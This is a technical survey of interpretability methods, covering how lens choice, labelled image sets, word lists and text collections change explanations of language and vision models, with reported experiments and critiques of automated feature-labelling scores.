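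The researchers tested the probes on exam questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two probes. In models with a moderate range of languages, such as Llama-3.1, it still strongly favoured English in the third quarter of the layers, where the cloud method already favoured the language of the question. The cloud method and the lens-based method also agreed poorly throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus.

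The cloud method can also mislead. Its examples are labelled by the language of the input, so it may detect traces of the prompt whatever language the model is computing in. It must divide its probability among the languages on its list. In Apertus-8B, it often picked a language that was neither English nor the language of the question. The model might be using a third language, but a region that several languages share could produce the same result. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and say they can't determine from their experiments which probe best reflects the computation.

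### London and 伦敦

The Jacobian lens adds another choice, the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only this text. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt that says the capital of China is Beijing and then asks for the capital of the UK. From the same activation at layer 26, a Jacobian lens fitted on English text returned "London", and one fitted on Chinese text returned 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

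The researchers fitted each lens on 100 texts. They compared the lenses at four layers, using 90 prompts for the English-German pair and 80 for the other pairs. The table shows how often two lenses returned different top tokens. The layer numbers are for Qwen and Ministral respectively.

| Model | Languages of the two lenses | Layer 21 / 22 | Layer 24 / 26 | Layer 26 / 28 | Layer 29 / 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
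| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows show the control, in which two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed at most 10% of the time. The choice of texts within a language therefore explains little of the disagreement between languages. Using 300 texts per lens on Qwen made little difference, and English–German disagreement at the earliest layer rose to 87%. A simplified variant of the tuned lens was also sensitive to the language of its texts, with up to 94% disagreement between English and Chinese.

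On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens returned mostly Latin script across the layers, while the Chinese lens returned mostly Chinese characters. Researchers using different lenses could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which language the model computes in. The split was less common with 300 texts, and it didn't occur for digits and proper nouns that are written the same way in both languages.

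The Jacobian lens may favor English words because of the texts used to fit it. It measures how an activation affects later words on average across those texts. In English texts, an activation that represents London will usually make the word "London" more likely. The lens for Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* was fitted on prompts similar to pretraining data. If most of those prompts were in English, this may have contributed to the English words the lens returned on Chinese prompts. The logit lens isn't fitted on texts, so this explanation doesn't apply to the results of Wendler et al. and Schut et al.

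### What the two readings share

He and colleagues then asked whether "London" and 伦敦 come first for similar reasons. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. It describes each token's vector *w* as

*w* = μ + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *r*

where μ is the average row, each *d*ᵢ is a feature that many tokens can share, *z*ᵢ is the amount of that feature in this token, and *r* is whatever the features miss. A token's score is the inner product of *w* with the activation *h*, after the lens has transformed it. The score therefore splits into parts, and feature *i* contributes *z*ᵢ(*h* · *d*ᵢ).

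Leaving out μ and *r*, suppose "London" consists of 2 units of a feature for the city and 1 unit of a feature for English, and 伦敦 consists of 2 units of the same city feature and 1 unit of a feature for Chinese. The English lens turns an activation into one with strengths of 3 on the city, 1 on English and 0 on Chinese. "London" then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 伦敦 scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. If the Chinese lens gives strengths of 3, 0 and 1 instead, the scores are reversed. The top token changes, but the city feature supplies 6 of its 7 points in both cases.

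In the real example, "London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature (the one with the largest contribution). Across all the Qwen prompts at layer 26, the English and German lenses had the same dominant feature 81% of the time. For the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure reached 78%. But these percentages include prompts where both lenses returned the same token. When the English and Chinese lenses returned different tokens, they had the same dominant feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. So only about half of the disagreements are like the London example.

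The overlap goes beyond a single feature. He and colleagues compared the full lists of feature contributions from English and Chinese lenses and found an average cosine of about 0.70. Different concepts from the same type of task scored below 0.10, so features common to all tokens can't explain the overlap. The fitting language still makes a substantial difference, since two lenses fitted in the same language scored 0.98–0.99 on Ministral.

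These features form another learned dictionary, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a different dictionary could divide the same score differently. The dictionary also describes the model's output vocabulary, so a feature shared by "London" and 伦敦 shows that their output vectors overlap, but not that the middle layers used that feature to find the answer.

### Swapping and steering

The language of the top token depends so much on the lens that it can't show which language the model computes in. Interventions are more direct evidence because they test how the model responds to a change, but their results also depend on the choice of direction.

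Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens returned "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the correct answer, 大. When they swapped these English words for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). They take this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and converts the result to Chinese.

The swap from the previous section changes something the model uses, but that may not be specifically English. For one pair of words, the swap amounts to adding a multiple of *v*(long) − *v*(big), where each *v* is a word's lens vector. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. "Big" and "long" then have the same English part, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves only the difference between the two concepts. Replacing 大 with 长 would push the activation in the same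 direction. Real vectors may not divide so neatly, but the shared features that He and colleagues found make this explanation plausible.

Schut and colleagues compared languages directly by pushing models towards a topic with vectors computed from sentences in different languages. They counted a success if the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. If models treated all languages alike, vectors from every language should work about equally well. However, a model trained mostly on English may represent topics more cleanly when the input is in English, which would make the English vectors better estimates of a shared concept.

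### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, avoided word vectors altogether by copying activations from one prompt to another, a method called activation patching. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second:

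- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

At this position, then, the model settles the output language before it receives the concept, and the two can change separately.

Next, the researchers averaged the activations for a concept over prompts in several languages and inserted the average where the model reads the word to be translated. The model translated the concept better with this average than with activations from a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement seems to come from mixing languages. The result held in five other models.

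This is good evidence that languages share a representation of simple concepts. None of the prompts used English, but the experiment doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model converted "Buch", "libro" and "книга" into the same English-like vector for "book", averaging would work just as well. Concepts that English has no word for would be a better test. Dumas and colleagues suggest the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, but they didn't study such words.

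### An early switch to English

Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching in *Language Defaults Before Content* to find when the language and the content of a translation become available. They copied last-token activations from a translation that a model did well into a translation of the same sentence that it did badly. In some pairs, the good translation was into English and the bad one into another language.

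In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching did little before layer 15. Around layers 15 to 16, it switched 68–94% of the outputs to English, depending on the pair. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, and so did the average over all sentences. The signal that caused the switch therefore contained no information about the particular sentence.

Content appeared one layer later. On a separate four-option reading test, copying in an activation from the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying in an activation from a different question left accuracy near chance. Choices between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, came at around layer 24, and patching rarely changed them. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths.

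The activations that caused the switch came from prompts that had asked for English, so the experiment shows that an instruction to write in English takes effect early. Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English, but the experiment does not show that a model translating into Chinese passes through English.

The language a model writes in can also differ from the language named in a reading. In the previous section, swapping the name of a passage's language didn't change how Claude continued the passage. But when Gurnee and colleagues asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

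Qian and Scherrer also tried to find the early English signal in a sparse autoencoder's features. The autoencoder reconstructed Gemma's activations well, and they checked by hand that their chosen features were related to the right languages. Copying whole activations or adding the average difference between prompts made 76–97% of outputs English. Adding and removing the chosen features left that share at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Someone who relied on this dictionary alone could have concluded that the model had no such signal.

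## A scene classifier explained with two labelled image sets

Token lenses get their reference entries from the model's vocabulary. Researchers who study image classifiers often use curated concepts instead, which people label in photographs. A method then looks for the labels that best match the network's activations or predictions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied three such methods to one network, using two sets of labelled photographs. Neuron 239 appeared to detect pool tables with one set and horses with the other.

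### Three ways to use labelled photographs

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, name individual neurons. Their image set, Broden, combines several collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, 1,197 in all. The method works in four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record where in the image the neuron is active.
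2. Keep the locations with the strongest 0.5% of activations across the whole set.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both active and labelled by the area that is either active or labelled. This score is called intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the active and labelled areas are equally large, that score means they share less than 8% of their area. But Bau and colleagues also ran a good null control, in which they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons. This mixes the neurons without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%, so the method doesn't find a label for just any direction.

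Network Dissection starts with a neuron and looks for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept, such as stripes, and look for a direction. A linear classifier that separates striped images from random ones supplies this direction, which they call the concept activation vector, *v*. They then calculate how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when an activation *a* moves slightly along *v*:

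*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where *h* is the class score. The result they report is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive.

Even a random collection of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and reject a concept unless its results differ consistently from 0.5. The striped images stay the same throughout, so this test can't measure how the results would change with a different set of striped images. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats both groups of images as random samples. It also warns that the result can vary a lot because only the sign of *S* counts, so a tiny change in the vector can change an image's contribution from 0 to 1.

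In the simplest of the three methods, Ramaswamy and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the human labels, without using its activations. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, but one explanation of the answer "bedroom" still had 37 terms, including +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky".

### One network, two explanations

The network was a ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the Places365 collection to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The two labelled sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of Broden. The regression gave these concepts the largest weights:

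| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

A reader would conclude from the ADE20k column that the network recognises a hockey arena much as a person does, but might suspect a serious fault in it after reading the Pascal column.

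Network Dissection labelled 123 neurons with both sets. According to the main text, 60 of them received very different labels (the appendix counts 69).

| Neuron | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |

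The researchers also computed concept activation vectors from each image set for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two sets combined. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.078 (0.087 in the table). Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine within about 0.044 of zero, so the match for a typical concept was only slightly better than chance.

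The vectors still detected their concepts. Their area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, averaged 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. The two "rock" vectors had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.83, respectively, although the cosine between them was −0.024.

A low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents rocks differently in the two sets. Suppose a rock always adds 2 to each of two coordinates. In one set, the first coordinate has a noise variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 100, and in the other set these are reversed. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance, so the two vectors point along (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Their cosine is 0.02 and each has an AUC of about 0.92, even though a rock changes the activation in the same way in both sets. Each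 vector is the direction that best separates the images in its set, and that direction depends on everything else in the images.

### Missing concepts, different images and correlated concepts

An explanation can change with the image set for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: a concept may be missing from one of the lists, the same label may cover different kinds of images, or concepts that occur together may be hard to tell apart.

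Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it detects something that Broden doesn't label. In a regression, a missing concept is harder to notice because other concepts can take its place. *V2C-CBM* (2025) classifies photographs of food by scoring them on 10,000 common English words. With one training image per class, removing the words that describe food cut accuracy from 58.6% to 29.7%. With all the training images, accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. With enough data, the classifier could make up for most of the loss by using words that don't describe food, and those words would then appear in its explanations.

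*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a check for concepts missing from a list. Researchers erase every listed concept from the activations and run the rest of the network. If many predictions stay the same, the list leaves out something the network relies on.

Both sets label all 32 concepts, so missing labels can't explain the low cosines for the 32 concept vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the images are the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

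Rare concepts also make scores less reliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score from *n* random images can be from its true value. If a concept appears in a share ρ of the images, the error in its AUC is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) )

For dogs, with δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.04 in Pascal and 0.14 in ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images. The formula accounts only for chance variation in sampling one kind of image, so we can't use it to predict how a score would change if the bedrooms looked different.

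*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows how large that change can be in an experiment with artificial images of robots. The researchers deliberately left the shape of the robots' feet out of the concept list. A classifier trained on one model's activations for robots with new types of feet identified the shape with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new types. The activations contained information about foot shape in both cases, but the direction learned from familiar feet didn't always work for new ones.

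Even within a single set, a vector for one concept can also pick up correlated concepts. Kim and colleagues computed a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. The vector had picked up clothing along with the job. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that using a classifier's accuracy to measure a concept's importance produces false positives, for example when the concept only tends to occur with the right answer.

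Network Dissection has a similar limitation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that an overlap between a neuron's active area and a labelled area doesn't show that the neuron plays the concept's role in the network. Showing that would require an intervention, such as removing the neuron.

### A neuron that detects both

Perhaps neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, and each image set revealed one of these responses. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Network Dissection returns only the highest-scoring concept.

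Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons in the appendix scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But IoU is a poor test of this when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron's active area covers 0.5% of an image set and horses cover 0.01%. Even if the neuron is active on every part of every horse, its score for "horse" can't exceed 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. A neuron with two meanings could therefore score below 0.04 for one of them. It would be more informative to show the network equal numbers of horse and pool table images and compare the neuron's activation on the two sets.

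Yan and colleagues give each neuron a set of labels instead of one. They resample the images with replacement 100 times, label the neuron on each sample, and add labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for 95 of the 100 results. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were fairly stable. Those of CLIP-Dissect, a method that doesn't need labelled regions, varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering". The researchers can guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, but only if that concept is among the candidates and scores clearly higher than the others. Resampling also can't provide new images of horses if the original collection has hardly any.

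### Should the images match the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each image set to reproduce the original predictions. The new predictions matched the original ones 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal.

They describe these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network a concept-based explanation can cover. However, the original last layer would have scored 100% with the same features, so the images didn't contain enough information to recover that layer, perhaps partly because there were too few of them. ADE20k's advantage could therefore reflect its size as well as its closer resemblance to Places365.

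The advice makes sense for describing how the network usually behaves. It is hard to learn how the network recognises hockey arenas from an image set with few ice rinks. Labels drawn from unlabelled text depend on the choice of text in the same way. The researchers admit that the advice is hard to follow, since few large image sets have concept labels.

A labelled image set that matches the training data still doesn't separate correlated concepts. If nearly every hockey photograph shows both ice and a grandstand, a matched set can't show which one the network uses. Finding out requires unusual images, such as a grandstand beside a car park. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make images with and without a concept, then checking how the prediction changes.

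### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scene

A network that recognises a bathroom by its toilet presumably has to recognise toilets first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of another ResNet18. They scored concepts and scenes by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the correct images above the rest, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept or scene is.

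The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of the ten scenes the researchers examined had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a reliable one. A network that often misses toilets, showers and bathtubs individually could still recognise most bathrooms from the combination. The comparison also favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise them, while some of the concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. The result gives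 a reason to doubt explanations like the one for "bathroom", but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### How many concepts people can use

The researchers also recruited 125 people online to use the explanations. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in an image and then guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

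| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers had selected images for which the network's choice would always rank first if a participant ticked every concept correctly. Missed or wrongly ticked concepts therefore explain much of the gap between 64% and 100%. Concepts also had little advantage over the example images, which took less time.

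Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. They were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8.

### Word lists in place of labelled photographs

Newer methods avoid labelled photographs by using CLIP, a pair of networks that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. The vector for any word can then be a dictionary entry. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. They describe an image's vector *z* by finding the weights *w* that minimise

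‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ Σ*w*ᵢ, with every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0

where the columns of *C* are the word vectors and λ sets how strongly the method prefers short descriptions. They first centre the image and word vectors separately, because CLIP puts images and text in different regions. Usually 5 to 20 words remain. Pictures of monarch butterflies, for example, often got "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly pictures that the researchers checked did contain purple flowers.

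As a control, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the words with 15,000 random vectors. These often rebuilt the image vectors about as accurately as the words did, measured by cosine similarity. The words did much better when the researchers used the rebuilt vectors to classify images. So a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the words are the right ones. The classification results suggest that the words capture much of an image's content.

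A list of 15,000 entries still has gaps. Many animals in ImageNet, a standard classification test, have no common name of one or two words, and adding longer names such as "American Staffordshire terrier" improved accuracy considerably. A list written by a language model did significantly worse than the list drawn from captions.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, report that their method is robust to the choice of list. They compared the caption list with another of 18,490 concepts. Accuracy was 47.4% and 48.0% on ImageNet and 61.6% and 62.7% on food, but 25.1% and 32.1% on flowers. The lists therefore give similar accuracy in two of the three cases, but these figures don't measure whether an image gets similar words from both, which is what Ramaswamy and colleagues compared. Some of the words are also odd.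 The strongest concept for cassette players was "casio g", apparently the beginning of a watch's name.

### Roman law and random strings

Classification accuracy can stay high even when the descriptions added to class names are meaningless. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, studied a method that improves CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions to class names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Averaged over eight image sets, CLIP's accuracy was 57.34% without descriptions, 58.56% with descriptions by GPT-3, and 58.57% with random words and characters. Every phrase still contained the class name, and the gain seems to come from averaging over many variations of the phrase.

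*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) finds that well-selected descriptions help, even in tests that exclude the benefit of averaging over class names. So although random words perform as well as GPT-3's unfiltered descriptions, this doesn't mean that the meaning of descriptions has no effect on CLIP.

The problem is more serious in concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. The scores are supposed to explain the prediction, but in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), 512 random words worked as well as 512 GPT-3 descriptions for identifying birds. With 64 words, the random ones did much worse.

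Linear algebra explains why the number matters:

1. Let *z* be an image vector with *d* entries, and let the rows of *C* be the vectors for *K* concepts. The concept scores are *s* = *Cz*.
2. If the concept vectors span all *d* dimensions, which requires *K* to be at least *d*, one can recover the image vector exactly as *z* = *C*⁺*s*, where *C*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *C*.
3. A linear classifier *Wz* is therefore the same as (*WC*⁺)*s*, which uses only the concept scores.

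Suppose the image vector is (0.6, 0.8), and two meaningless strings have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 1.4 and −0.2. Half their sum is 0.6 and half their difference is 0.8, so the whole image vector can be recovered from the two scores. With only one string, half of the vector would be lost, and the choice of string would matter.

Later experiments fit this explanation. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), as the number of random directions grew, their accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and learned concepts did only marginally better. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), selected concepts beat random subsets of the same list by 27.7 percentage points with 50 concepts and 23.8 with 100. With much larger subsets, random selection did equally well or slightly better.

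In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law and, separately, random strings of letters as concept lists. In a linear model, both lists gave over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. They then added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, so that the layers no longer collapsed into a single linear classifier. With this change, random strings gave accuracy about 25 points lower than relevant concepts did. This makes accuracy a better test of the concept list, but the random strings still did far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

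Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require training a model. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, and measure their entropy. The maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, when all the concepts match equally well. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller on birds, at 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law. Low entropy shows that a few concepts stand out, but they could still be the wrong ones.

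A short list of concepts isn't always a safeguard either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with a phrase such as "bird pizza". One type of model could still predict the right class from only one or two of these phrases, because its automatic labeller looks for each class's own concepts only in images of that class. "Bird pizza" can come to identify one species of bird, even though the phrase describes nothing in the picture.

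## A BERT neuron labelled from different text collections

The methods in the previous section need people to label photographs or choose concepts first. Researchers who study language models often skip that step. They find the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and name the neuron after what those sentences have in common. The text collection that supplies the sentences then serves as the reference, in place of a list of concepts.

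The procedure also works for any other direction. An activation's strength along a direction is the inner product of the two, and a neuron is the special case where the direction picks out a single coordinate.

### One neuron, four collections

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* tested this kind of labelling on BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. The researchers used four text collections: questions from the website Quora, questions paired with sentences that may answer them, Wikipedia, and books. For each collection, annotators read the sentences that most activated a neuron and noted any pattern.

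One of the paper's examples is neuron 221 in layer 12. The sentences that activated it most seemed to share a simple theme within a collection, but the theme differed between collections. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the neurons studied.

| What the annotators read | How often they saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
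| Sentences chosen at random | 14% |

The last two rows are null controls for different questions. Annotators saw patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role. But they rarely saw patterns in randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't imagining most of them, and the top sentences for even a random direction do tend to resemble each other.

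### Why the top sentences look alike

The researchers give three causes. One is annotator error, and the 14% is a rough estimate of its size. The other two are that, in BERT's activation space, each text collection occupies its own region and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar.

Sentences from each text collection occupy a separate region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together within a region are similar. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, and its top sentences in each collection are the ones furthest along that direction. These sentences might share one pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another, so someone who looks at only the first collection will conclude that the neuron represents the first pattern. The sentences furthest along any other direction are also close together and similar, which is why random directions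 yield top sentences with a shared pattern as well as neurons do.

The paper also found directions that correspond to the same concept in more than one collection. A label that fits several collections is therefore better supported than one that comes from a single collection.

### Labels written and scored by language models

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an automated version of top-example labelling:

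1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, called the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked.
3. Have the explainer write a label. For passages with phrases such as "circle back" and "will return to", it wrote a label about directional movement or change, often a return.
4. Give the label to another model, called the scorer, and measure how well it can predict the feature's activity in other passages.

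There are several ways to do the last step. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Of these three, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

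The text collection can determine whether a feature gets a label at all. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues used a collection closer to the autoencoder's training text, the share of inactive features fell to 1%.

### High scores without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule that ignores the label can do better than the scorers, even though the scores are supposed to reveal bad labels. The evidence comes from fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores.

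In these tests, the passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long and usually centred on the token with the highest activation. The ninth token was almost always marked in these passages and almost never in the others. The rule "say yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels and 0.5 for guessing. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

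A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence for a label unless it exceeds what such rules achieve on the same passages. The scorers did not necessarily use the shortcut, since they usually answered correctly in the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also cut new passages at random positions, so that the peak could be anywhere. One scorer's predictions then correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The labels do contain information about the features, but much less than a score of 0.838 might suggest.

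The choice of examples is another source of instability. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored features of two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the features with the highest scores changed. The top tens from two general web collections, the Pile and C4, overlapped less than two random picks of 10 features out of 250, which would share 0.4 features on average. Top tens from different draws of examples within the same collection overlapped about as much as random picks would.

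Rewording the labels had little effect on scores other than fuzzing. Automatic measures of text similarity rated labels from different conditions as similar even when the labels' scores differed widely. These measures may rate any two vague descriptions as similar, so a high rating doesn't show that the labels agreed.

Small samples may explain some of the instability. Each collection had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, about 3% of what Paulo and colleagues used. A feature that is active once in 10,000 tokens would appear only about 32 times. Larger collections might produce steadier rankings. Many comparisons between autoencoders rely on the same kind of score, but in this study the type of autoencoder never accounted for more than 11% of the variation in scores.

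### One label for 101 features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that an expert had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. The expert's notes mention differences that this label leaves out, such as whether a feature was active in algebra or in several languages.

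McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits, and if *n* features share a label, the label leaves log₂ *n* of those bits missing. Suppose there are four features, three labelled "plural nouns" and one labelled "she". Identifying a feature takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the labels leave an average of ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits missing. For the 722 features, the labels left 2.85 of the 9.50 bits missing, the amount needed to pick one feature out of about seven.

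McCann expects automated labels to repeat more often than the expert's, because explainers also write short descriptions and have less information than the expert had. On the other hand, many of the hand-labelled features concern grammar, with labels such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so their labels probably repeat more often than those of features chosen at random.

Detection scores can't reveal a collision, because they only measure how well a label separates passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. McCann proposes testing each label on passages that activate one feature but not a similar one. If "plural nouns" describes both features, the score should be about 0.5, no better than guessing. Nobody has yet tried this at scale. A less demanding proposal divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, but this would also penalise correct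 labels when a model represents the same concept in several layers.

### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

A set of examples usually supports more than one label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled "third-person singular verbs" but that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fitted the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but new texts written to match the label didn't activate the feature. Another feature had a label about web development, and texts written to match that label didn't activate it either. It responded to material about the programming language Dart.

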